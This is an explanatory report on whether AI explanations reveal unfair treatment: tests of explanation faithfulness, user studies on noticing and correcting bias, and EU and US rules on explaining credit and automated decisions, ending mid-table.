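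Rawal and colleagues developed a test called AXE for deciding which explanation to believe. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the real people most similar to the person being judged on those features alone, and checks whether the model's decisions about them predict its decision about that person. Suppose a model approves every man and refuses every woman. If the explanation ranks sex highest, the most similar people are all of the same sex and received the same decision, so the prediction is right. If it ranks income highest, they include both men and women, and the prediction is often wrong.

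The researchers used data on credit and crime to test AXE on ten models they knew decided by race or sex. Explanations that named the protected attribute scored between 0.96 and 1, and those that named another feature scored at most 0.79. Two older tests, which alter features and measure how much the output changes, gave the right answer in only half of their comparisons.

These were easy cases because each model relied on one feature. AXE measures how well a feature predicts the model's decisions, so it would probably struggle to distinguish race from a very close proxy. This may not matter much to a regulator, since a model that relies on a near-perfect proxy for race is also a problem.

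Differences between explanations can also be misleading. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) compared similarly accurate models of house prices and wine quality. If SHAP ranks a different feature first for each of two models, each model should respond more strongly to its own top feature than the other model does, but this was false in 66% to 76% of such cases. About 26% to 33% of the features that SHAP or LIME rated as irrelevant still noticeably affected the prediction or the explanation when changed, so a low rank is weak evidence that a model ignores a feature.

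### Explanations that differ by group

A model can treat two groups' applications equally but for different reasons. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, survey more than 300 publications and argue that researchers should study the fairness of a model's reasons separately from the fairness of its outcomes. They imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. The bank approves both, but its model gives one applicant more points for income and deducts more from the other for debt. With invented points and a cut-off of zero, the scores might look like this.

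| | Applicant in group A | Applicant in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +40 | +25 |
| Debts | −10 | −20 |
| Total | +30 | +5 |

Approval rates would not show the difference, but if each applicant later lost another 10 points, the bank would refuse only the one in group B.

Popoola and Sheppard's condition for fair explanations is:

P(E | x, a) = P(E | x, b)

People with the same task-relevant features should get the same explanations, whatever their group. Applying this standard requires deciding which features are relevant, so part of the argument about fairness becomes an argument about that choice. Spieker and colleagues found that explanations can differ when models behave alike, so unequal explanations are a reason to investigate a model but don't prove that it is biased.

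Popoola and Sheppard also want every group to be equally able to understand and act on explanations, which they say no existing measure captures. They conclude that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. Outputs alone do not determine why a model treats people as it does, so an auditor has to add assumptions about causes.

An explanation can also be less accurate for one group than for another. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied explanations that use a simple model to imitate a complex one. It measured fidelity, or how closely the simple model's outputs match the complex model's. Fidelity is narrower than faithfulness, because two models can produce the same outputs for different reasons. Across four datasets, fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21%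 below the average.

They also proved that these differences can distort a measured disparity:

explanation's gap − model's gap = difference between the groups' average errors

Suppose a bank's model approves 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A simple imitation of it gets one man wrong, whom it refuses, and eight women wrong, whom it approves. It now approves 49 men and 48 women. The imitation matches the model for 191 of 200 people, or 95.5%, which sounds excellent. But it shows a gap of 1 point when the real gap is 10. (The average errors are −1 point for men and +8 for women, which accounts for the missing 9 points.)

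### A limit on complete faithfulness

One might hope that a better method would avoid all these faults. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that no method can always provide an explanation that is both readable and completely faithful. According to their theorem, these four conditions cannot all hold at once:

- The environment is complex. They measure this by C(y | x), the Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output y from the input x.
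- The model performs well. If Q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the right output, then −log Q(y | x) should be small. In bits, it is 1 if the probability is a half and 10 if it is about one in a thousand.
- The explanation is interpretable. The proof requires only that it be short, because people can't understand something too long to read. Its length is |e| characters of at most L bits each.
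- The explanation is completely faithful. A fixed program must be able to compute the model's probabilities from it, as precisely as anyone likes.

The theorem is an inequality, where E is the average over cases and c is a constant that does not depend on the model:

E[−log Q(Y | X)] + E[L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y | X)] + c

The proof uses the fact that a completely faithful explanation lets a computer recover the model's probabilities. The computer can then assign shorter codes to more likely outputs, so the right output needs a code of about −log Q bits. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces the right output, so their combined length must be at least that of the shortest such program. The extra logarithm accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

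For example, suppose the right output has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the model's loss is 2,000 bits. Ignoring the small terms, the explanation needs at least 8,000 bits, or about 1,140 characters at 7 bits each. A person could read that in a minute or two. If both figures were a thousand times larger, the explanation would be as long as a big novel. Nobody can calculate the complexity of a real environment, so the theorem proves that there is a limit but not what it is.

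Suzuki and Wang think a faithful explanation of a chatbot would be far too long for a person to read. A model's published weights are a completely faithful explanation, but even a small language model with 7 billion weights takes up 28 billion bits in compressed form. At their estimate of human reading speed, reading that much would take seven years without sleep. A shorter explanation might exist, but they doubt it, because before large models arrived, nobody managed to write a short program that handled language well.

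The theorem allows complete explanations of models in simple environments, and of simpler models that perform worse. It doesn't limit explanations that are almost completely faithful, or that cover only part of a model's behaviour. It also allows short explanations when outputs are complex only because they are random. For example, a sequence of 1,000 coin flips has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but even the best model has a loss of 1,000 bits, so the explanation can be very short.

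Many of the decisions in debates about fairness, such as whether to grant a loan, are a yes or a no. Such a decision takes one bit to write down, so under the inequality a faithful explanation of it need not be long. The theorem matters more for systems that write long answers or produce images. Suzuki and Wang conclude that those who govern such systems should assume that explanations are incomplete. They also conclude that explanations should cover the behaviour that matters for a model's use. To judge fairness, people may need a reliable answer only to a narrow question, such as whether changing an applicant's race changes the decision.

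### Turning an explanation into evidence

Suppose an insurer tells a regulator that age has little effect on its prices and supplies a flat plot as evidence. The regulator could first follow Huang and Hooker's recommendation to examine the model's outputs for actual groups, such as age bands or locations, and treat plots as "signals, not proof". In the driving example, this would reveal the £400 difference. To find out whether age itself causes the difference, the regulator could compare customers of different ages with similar driving histories, if there are enough of them. If there are none, as in the driving example, the data can't separate age from experience, and the insurer should say so instead of relying on the plot.

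The regulator should also ask for results by group, including the model's error rate and how closely the explanation matches the model. An average fidelity of 95.5% would not have revealed the bank's 10-point gap. Where possible, the tests should change only one thing in a realistic record. In the hiring study by Karvonen and Marks, comparing the same CV under two names exposed a bias that did not appear in the model's written reasons.

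Finally, someone other than the insurer should choose the cases and the method, so that the insurer cannot publish only the most flattering explanation. An independent auditor could fix the method in advance, run the model on customers the insurer did not select, and retrain it several times to see whether the explanation changes. The auditor would need access to the model and the data, or at least an arrangement like Amsterdam's, where outsiders wrote the tests and the city ran them. If the insurer refuses, the regulator can still collect the prices that customers of different ages paid. Those prices would show whether the flat plot accurately described what people pay, though they would not explain the model.

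## Do explanations help people notice and correct bias?

A faithful explanation does little for fairness if the people who read it misunderstand or ignore it. Suppose a bank gives its loan officers a model that unfairly lowers women's scores, along with an explanation of each score. The explanations might affect whether the officers feel the model is fair, whether they notice this bias, and whether they approve more of the creditworthy women it would reject.

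Someone might trust a model because its explanations look thorough, without noticing its bias, or might notice the bias and follow the advice anyway. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, found that researchers mostly asked people how fair a system seemed, and only a few measured whether people went along with unfair recommendations.

### What makes a model seem fair

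In an early experiment, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 online workers to judge a model that predicted reoffending. They trained it on the COMPAS data, with race as one of the features. Each participant saw six defendants and one of four styles of explanation:

- Influence: plus and minus signs show how much each feature counts in the model.
- Demographic: percentages show how often past defendants of each age, race and so on had the predicted outcome.
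- Sensitivity: a counterfactual states what would have reversed this defendant's prediction.
- Case-based: a percentage shows how often past defendants with the same details had the predicted outcome.

Half the participants judged a model trained on the original data, and the other half judged one trained on data that the researchers had corrected for racial bias. Participants rated the corrected model as fairer on a scale from 1 to 7. They also gave lower ratings to predictions that would have flipped if the person's race had been different. This was the clearest effect in the study. The sensitivity and case-based styles, which explain a single decision, exposed these cases better than the two styles that describe the whole model.

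However, people's reactions depended on what they already believed. A third of the participants thought it was fair to use race or were neutral about it, and learning that race had decided a prediction did not lower their ratings in the same way. The finding that sensitivity explanations worked best on the uncorrected model was statistically significant only after Dodge and colleagues added these views to their analysis. They had tried several versions of that analysis, so the result needs to be replicated.

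Beliefs about why groups differ matter too. A model may be less accurate for one group because the data are biased or because the task is harder for that group. Infra-marginality is the problem of judging fairness between groups whose underlying data differ. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with questions about a system that detects cancer. In one question, a model trained only on patients of race A is 88% accurate, and one trained only on patients of race B is 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three possible models for both groups.

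| Option | Accuracy for race A | Accuracy for race B |
|---|---|---|
| Match the higher figure | 88% | 88% |
| Match the average | 83% | 83% |
| Keep the gap | 88% | 78% |

When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants were not told their accuracy, participants preferred equal accuracy. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants rated keeping the gap highest on average. This is surprising, because giving both groups the higher accuracy would help race B without harming race A. The evidence that participants preferred keeping the gap to this option was statistically weak, but the evidence that they preferred it to giving both groups the average accuracy was clearer. Tong and colleagues think people used the separate models as a reference point. Some may also have doubted that 88% was achievable for both groups.

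People no longer clearly preferred to keep the gap when the group with worse results had less training data. Their preference was stronger when that group had three or 20 times more data, which ruled out a shortage as the explanation. People seem to tolerate a gap more readily when they think the task is harder for one group.

That distinction is reasonable, but it gives influence to whoever supplies the reason. A hospital could make a gap seem fair by saying that one group's cancers are harder to detect, when the real cause is bad labels. The participants were also unusual, since most had some technical background and only 85 of the 380 people who began the survey finished it and passed the researchers' checks for careful answers.

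### Noticing a bias

People can notice a bias more easily when an explanation names the protected attribute. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model biased against women. One version of the model used gender, while the other used the applicant's university, with women's colleges acting as a proxy for gender. Some participants also saw a feature attribution chart for each applicant.

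When the model used gender, the charts lowered people's agreement that it was fair across genders by 0.89 points on a five-point scale. The share of people who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model rose by 33 percentage points. When the model used university, neither figure changed significantly. One participant thought that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to tell from the charts whether the model was discriminating.

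Disclosure helped when the model's bias operated through a proxy, the applicant's college. After participants had reviewed ten applicants, the researchers told them that the model had favoured men, and told some of them which colleges mostly women attended. Among participants who had both facts and the charts, the fairness rating fell by 0.66 points.

A different approach is to show people the results for each group, so that they don't have to infer a bias from individual decisions. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, built a dashboard called FairAware that does this, and tested it with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. It displayed the results of an algorithm that suggests vacancies to candidates. The researchers had invented 10,000 candidates and built in biases by age, gender and language, so they knew which biases there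 were to find.

The dashboard used four measures of fairness:

- Group balance compares how often a group gets suggestions with the average.
- The impact ratio divides a group's rate of suggestions by that of the best-treated group.
- Consistency is the share of similar candidates who got the same result.
- What-if fairness is the share of candidates whose result would change if their gender, for example, were different.

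Participants first had to choose an attribute, such as age, and name the group that fared worst. Of the 70 participants, 42 (60%) did so correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 71%. Another 14 gave unclear answers, usually writing "gender" without saying which one. The remaining 14 were wrong, but only four of them named the wrong group, and most of the other ten were too vague. Some of the failures may therefore reflect how people worded their answers rather than what they saw.

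People who spent longer on the task did better, and successful participants tended to be younger. Experience in human resources made no significant difference. Understanding the measures, as tested by a questionnaire, also made no significant difference, probably because the dashboard displayed the worst-scoring groups and people only had to read them off.

Participants' understanding was poor. The median questionnaire score rose from 39.6% before the tasks to 43.2% afterwards, but practice may explain the gain because people answered the same questions both times. Before the tasks, 40 participants picked the correct definition of the impact ratio from a list. Asked next to explain it in their own words, 16 of them scored zero, even though the list was still on the screen. People who felt familiar with fairness measures were more confident that they understood the tool, but did not score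 significantly better.

This matters more for the second task, in which participants set a fairness policy. The dashboard combined the four measures into one score for each group, and users decided how much each measure should count. The invented example below uses two of the measures, and higher scores are fairer.

| Group | Group balance | What-if fairness | Score with equal weights | Score if what-if fairness counts three times as much |
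|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 90 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| People over 54 | 60 | 70 | 65 | 67.5 |

With equal weights, older people appear worst off, but with the other weights, women do. Someone who doesn't understand the measures could set the weights without realising that they affect which group appears worst off. Verheyden and colleagues did not score the answers because there is no single correct policy. Fourteen participants called the page for setting weights one of the most helpful parts of the dashboard, and 11 called it one of the least helpful, often because they did not yet understand the measures.

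The third task was to find what else might have influenced the bias. The dashboard had a "causal analysis" page for this, but only ten people used it. Of the seven who named it as the most helpful page, two had used it for the task, and two others could not read its graph correctly.

The algorithm matched candidates to vacancies by their skills, and women did worse because the researchers had given them two fewer skills on average. The graph on that page showed correlations, and skills were not among its seven attributes. Women in the data were more likely to have employment gaps, so even a careful user could have wrongly concluded that the gaps were the cause.

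### From noticing to deciding

People who notice a bias do not necessarily correct it. In the loan experiment, the model approved women at 0.67 times the rate of men. By this measure, people working with the model were always fairer than the model alone, but the charts made them less fair.

| Effect of adding charts | Model uses gender | Model uses university |
|---|---|---|
| Women's approval rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |
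| Women's approval rate | −13 points | −7 points |
| Men's approval rate | −4 points (not significant) | No change |
| Accuracy | +4 points | +2 points |

When the model used gender, the charts therefore made people more likely both to call it unfair and to agree with its predictions. Their accuracy rose because Goyal and colleagues had built the data so that women repaid on time less often than men, which meant that agreeing with the biased model counted as correct.

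Participants' comments suggest why this happened. People without charts judged universities by their own ideas of prestige. Some people with charts followed the model instead and wrote that a women's college was not a good one. People may accept the reason an explanation gives without asking whether it is a good one. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin on bids for rental housing, in which explanations also led to less fair decisions. The effect continued after participants lost access to the model.

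Disclosing the bias helped people who had charts make fairer decisions. When the model used university and participants learned which colleges were mostly for women, the approval ratio rose by 0.16. But everyone received some disclosure before the second set of applicants, so practice may have contributed to the rise. People with both charts and disclosures were also not significantly fairer than people who had seen neither, so the disclosure seems mainly to have undone the harm from the charts.

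*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result. Forty-eight Americans with no special expertise granted or denied parole to invented candidates based on the COMPAS data. The sample had equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each participant decided unaided, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart about the AI's fairness, in varying orders. The chart showed how biased the AI supposedly was, which racial group it disadvantaged, and how much each feature contributed.

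The study used no real AI. The researchers made the advice right half the time for every group and generated the charts from random numbers, with half indicating high bias and half low bias. This kept a real model's biases out of the experiment, but it also meant that neither the advice nor the chart could help anyone identify who would reoffend.

The researchers counted a decision as correct if it denied parole to someone who later reoffended or granted it to someone who did not. For each participant, they calculated the gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates and between men and women, ignoring its direction. The last row of the table gives the average gap one would expect from an unbiased person who has a 60% chance of deciding each case correctly.

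| | Unaided | AI advice | AI advice and fairness chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Accuracy gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap expected by chance | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the gaps fell by more than half. Seven of the ten fairness measures differed significantly across the three conditions, even after a strict correction for the number of tests. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer.

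A simpler explanation is the number of decisions, because chance alone produces large gaps when people decide only a few cases. In the unaided condition, each participant saw just two Black and two white candidates who would not reoffend, so wrongly refusing one of the four was enough to create a 50-point gap in the false positive rate. With 32 decisions, chance errors largely even out.

Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study found that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect. But the gaps they observed are close to those expected from an unbiased person, and slightly lower in the conditions with advice. The balanced advice could explain that difference, since anyone who always followed it would have been equally accurate for every group. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the charts reduced bias, or even that the unaided participants were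 biased.

The study also reports more accurate refusals. Among the candidates whom participants refused, the share who went on to reoffend was 45% in the unaided condition, 53% with advice and 63% with the chart. The unaided figure is odd because half of the candidates reoffended, so anyone who decides correctly more than half the time must be right in more than half of their refusals. One possible reason is that the calculation counted a zero whenever someone refused nobody in a group, which would happen more often with fewer decisions.

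Participants correctly identified the amount of bias shown in the chart 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They agreed with 58.9% of the advice without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their rating of how easy the system was to use fell from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. A better test would give everyone the same number of decisions in each condition and check whether they rejected advice more often when the chart warned of high bias. It would also record which group each error harmed, to distinguish a shared prejudice from random mistakes.

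### Why the results differ

The findings conflict partly because researchers measured different things. Dodge and colleagues found that explanations helped people see a racial problem, while Goyal and colleagues found that explanations led to less fair decisions. Both can be true, because the loan experiment found both effects in the same people. Verheyden and colleagues tested whether participants could find a disadvantaged group, but what participants did next did not affect any candidate's outcome.

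The type of explanation also matters. A chart of feature contributions shows what contributed to a particular score, which can make the score more convincing, while a fairness chart or a disclosure warns people about the model. This difference might explain why Daish and colleagues got a more favourable result than Goyal and colleagues, but the studies also differed in the number of decisions, so comparing them can't settle the question. The improvement after disclosure in the loan experiment is better evidence that warnings help, although that improvement was limited.

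The tasks also differed in what people had to do to be fair. In the loan experiment, they had to override a model biased against women. In the parole experiment, they could be equally accurate for each group just by following balanced advice. InterFair's users could change how much the model relied on gendered words. Fairness meant equal approval rates in the loan experiment and equal accuracy in the parole experiment.

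None of these experiments shows how loan officers or parole boards would behave. Most participants were lay people working online for a small payment, and nobody lost a loan or stayed in prison because of their answers. Real decision-makers might take more care, or they might follow the model because disagreeing with it is harder to defend. They may also have less time, and time is what helped people find biases in the dashboard. The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers, but with 35 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference.

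Research on recruiters suggests that professionals can reduce a model's bias without an explanation. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored candidate selections for gender fairness, where higher is fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, compared with 0.791 when recruiters chose among them and 0.813 when recruiters searched by hand. Selections were fairest when recruiters searched by hand after looking at the recommendations, so seeing the recommendations may have helped even though they were less fair themselves.

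A bank could test whether explanations help its loan officers by showing them to a randomly chosen half of the officers. It would then compare the two groups' approval rates for men and women with similar records and, later, the share of approved applicants who repaid. Asking the officers whether the model seemed fair would be cheaper, but they could say yes even if the explanations had made their decisions worse.

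## Does the law ask for an explanation or for a fair outcome?

In Europe and the United States, separate rules give the refused loan applicant a right to an explanation and a right to fair treatment. One set requires organisations to explain certain decisions to the people they affect, and the other prohibits organisations from discriminating, whether or not they explain their decisions.

A bank may meet a duty to explain its lending decisions while breaking discrimination law, or comply with discrimination law while failing to explain its decisions. Suppose one bank's model deducts points for part-time work, which has no bearing on whether people repay. More women than men work part-time, so the bank refuses creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. It truthfully lists part-time work among the reasons in its refusal letters. A second bank's model treats men and women alike, but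 the bank's letters give only "our lending criteria" as the reason.

Discrimination can be direct or indirect. A bank discriminates directly if it treats someone worse because of a protected attribute, for example by deducting points for being a woman. It discriminates indirectly if it applies a neutral-looking rule that puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification, as the first bank does. (American lawyers call these disparate treatment and disparate impact. How far American law prohibits disparate impact depends on the statute and is disputed.) To prove indirect discrimination, the applicant has to know how the rule affects other people, which she can't learn from an explanation of her own refusal.

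### A phone contract for €10 a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. It lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Where such decisions are allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, people can also give their point of view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

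In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions is "a genuine right to an explanation". A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments.

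The operator issued the refusal, but the company that calculated the score still had to explain it. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, traces this duty to a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Under that ruling, a credit score is itself an automated decision if another business "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract.

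Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain its assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that it had to protect trade secrets, and lost in 2019. It had told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that this information was enough, so CK sued again.

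The next court noticed something odd. The information the company had given CK showed very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. An expert advised the court that CK needed at least:

- the personal data that the company had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that each factor received in her case
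- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its account.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because she couldn't be expected to follow either. A complicated model does not excuse the company from explaining. The Court suggested that a counterfactual might be enough if it showed how much different data would have changed the result. It also held that the company must explain why the assessment it used differed from the one it had shown CK.

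"Equal weighting" is a flawed explanation. Suppose the company scores each factor from 0 to 100 and requires an average of at least 50.

| Factor | CK's value |
|---|---|
| Age | 60 |
| Address | 20 |
| Sex | 55 |
| Average | 45 |

Knowing that the weights are equal doesn't help CK find the problem. If the company told her she would have passed with an address worth 35, she could check whether it had the right address or object to its use of addresses.

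But suppose being male scores 75. A man with CK's age and address would average 51.7 and get the contract. The company would have to tell CK that it used her sex. That would give her a good lead for a discrimination claim, since EU law separately prohibits sex discrimination in the supply of goods and services. It is less clear whether the company would have to tell her that her sex changed the result. One could read the Court's suggestion as covering every item of data, or as letting the company choose which counterfactual to give. If her address served as a proxy for ethnicity, a list of the data used would not mention ethnicity.

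### Who gets to see a trade secret?

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

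This matters for accountability because it gives a forum access to information that the company would rather keep private. The forum could also examine the list of other people's scores that the expert wanted in order to check the company's honesty. If the list also recorded each person's sex, a court could compare how men and women fared, although the judgment does not require anyone to do so.

### Article 86 and its start date

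The EU's AI Act also gives a right to an explanation to people affected by "high-risk" systems, which Annex III of the act lists by use. The list covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, including credit scoring. Under *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a person can ask the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

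Article 86 covers some decisions that the GDPR right does not, because it includes those an organisation makes "on the basis of" a system's output. It could therefore help an applicant whose loan officer looked at the score before refusing her. However, it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right (*Article 86 right to explanation of individual decision making*). A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR.

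In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act. It postponed the main high-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Article 86 keeps the act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right in Chapter IX. The amending regulation changes Articles 77 and 95 but none between them. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, confirms that the general start date is unchanged.

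It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part, so a bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have postponed the article but didn't.

A transitional rule makes her case harder. If a high-risk system is already in use when the postponed rules start, the act applies to it only if its design changes significantly after that. Read literally, this exempts older systems from Article 86 too, unless they change in that way. On that reading, the right to an explanation would cover no system before December 2027, and many older systems would stay exempt afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The amendments do not settle whether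 the literal reading is correct. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request if the decision was fully automated.

### Permission to look for bias

Outcome testing requires data on group membership, but the GDPR restricts the use of "special categories" of data. These include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age. The original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems.

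The conditions are strict:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough for the purpose.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data, secures them and controls who has access.
- Nobody outside the organisation receives the data or gets access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed them.

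The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), notes that the European Commission had proposed allowing such use where "necessary". The Council and the Parliament raised the standard to "strictly necessary".

Under the ban on sharing, an insurer could not give an outside auditor data on its customers' ethnic origins. The insurer could probably still run the auditor's tests itself, as Amsterdam did for the journalists.

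However, the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment does not require anyone to look for bias. An organisation that expects an embarrassing result can choose not to check. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for possible bias and act against it, but that duty is among those postponed to December 2027.

Even then, developers will not have to send their findings to refused applicants. Instead, the amended Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce discrimination law obtain documents through the regulator that supervises the AI system. These bodies could learn about a disparity that no applicant could discover alone.

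### What Colorado dropped

In 2024, Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which would have required developers and deployers to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Before it took effect, the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, lists what was removed.

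| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Run a risk-management programme and assess impacts | Yes | No |
| Report to the state's attorney general | Yes | No |
| Tell people about the system and explain bad outcomes | Yes | Yes |
| Let people correct data and request human review | Yes | Yes |

Colorado's new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, even if a person makes the final choice. *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, contrasts this with California's rules, which start on the same day but cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making.

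An organisation must tell people in advance that it uses such technology, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the outcome is bad for someone, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how to find out the system's name and developer, and the types and sources of personal data the system used. A bad outcome can include worse terms, such as a much higher interest rate that effectively puts a loan out of reach.

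The person can then correct factual errors in the data, but not a score or prediction. She can also ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, consider the original evidence and not simply default to the system's output.

The law gives the reviewer more information than it gives the applicant. The reviewer must be able to understand the "principal factors" behind the output, but the law does not list them among the things the applicant must receive. The 2024 law would have required giving the applicant a statement of the principal reasons for the decision. The attorney general must adopt more detailed rules on these notices by 1 January 2027, and those rules could reduce the difference between what the reviewer and the applicant receive.

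Colorado also treats trade secrets differently from the EU. An organisation may withhold them from the applicant if it tells her it is withholding something, and no authority or court automatically looks at what it withheld.

### Who enforces Colorado's law?

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. If a violation can be fixed, the organisation usually gets 60 days to fix it before the attorney general can sue, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This grace period ends in 2030. The Colorado General Assembly set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little staff, the attorney general may struggle to check many notices.

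A refused applicant cannot sue under this law for a missing explanation, but she can still sue for discrimination. The Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act and federal discrimination laws continue to apply, and the new law makes clear that developers and deployers can both be liable under state law. Using an automated system does not excuse discrimination, and an organisation that complies fully with the new law, including its notice requirements, can still lose a discrimination case.

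Discrimination is still illegal, but the 2024 law would have required organisations to look for problems before anyone complained. Discrimination law mostly works afterwards, and depends on someone suspecting unfair treatment and finding evidence of it. The new law removes the duty to assess impacts and does not give applicants the figures they would need to assess those impacts themselves.

Supporters of the change had practical reasons. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that critics had called the old law too complex and burdensome. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first was "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

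In April 2026 xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued over the 2024 law, arguing that it violated free speech and equal protection, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. On 27 April a federal court blocked enforcement, as Scace reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

The order also covers any law that replaced the 2024 one in that legislative session. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the attorney general had agreed to the pause, which lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to suspend the law. In May 2026, the firm expected xAI to file a new request by 11 June and warned that the new law's start could be delayed if the court granted it. EPIC thought some or all of xAI's claims might become moot because the new law had removed many of the provisions xAI objected to.

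### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since long before AI laws existed. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify her of its decision. It can include the reasons in that notice or tell her how to request them. The lender must name the main factors that counted against her, such as "length of employment" or "too much debt compared with income", and cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score.

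This duty is part of the act itself, so a regulator cannot abolish it by changing its own rules. Colorado's 2026 legislation also relies on it. A lender that sends the federal notice does not need to send a separate Colorado notice if the federal one contains everything Colorado requires, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor.

The federal rule gives the applicant the main reasons for the refusal, which Colorado's own list leaves out. But the official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against her. "Length of employment" could mean that she changed jobs too recently or that the model deducted points for a career break. She could ask the lender which it was, but she could not learn from the notice whether women lose more points for this factor than men.

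The same act prohibits lenders from discriminating by sex, race and several other attributes. If the lender had refused her because she was a woman, it would have to say so in the letter or break the duty to explain as well. The letter is much less useful when a lender relies on a proxy for sex, because the lender could truthfully give "length of employment" as its reason without ever having checked how that factor affects women.

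### What a refused applicant can demand

The table shows what the applicant could get if each rule covered her case.

| Rule | What she can get | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | An explanation of how the system used her data, if the decision was fully automated | Now |
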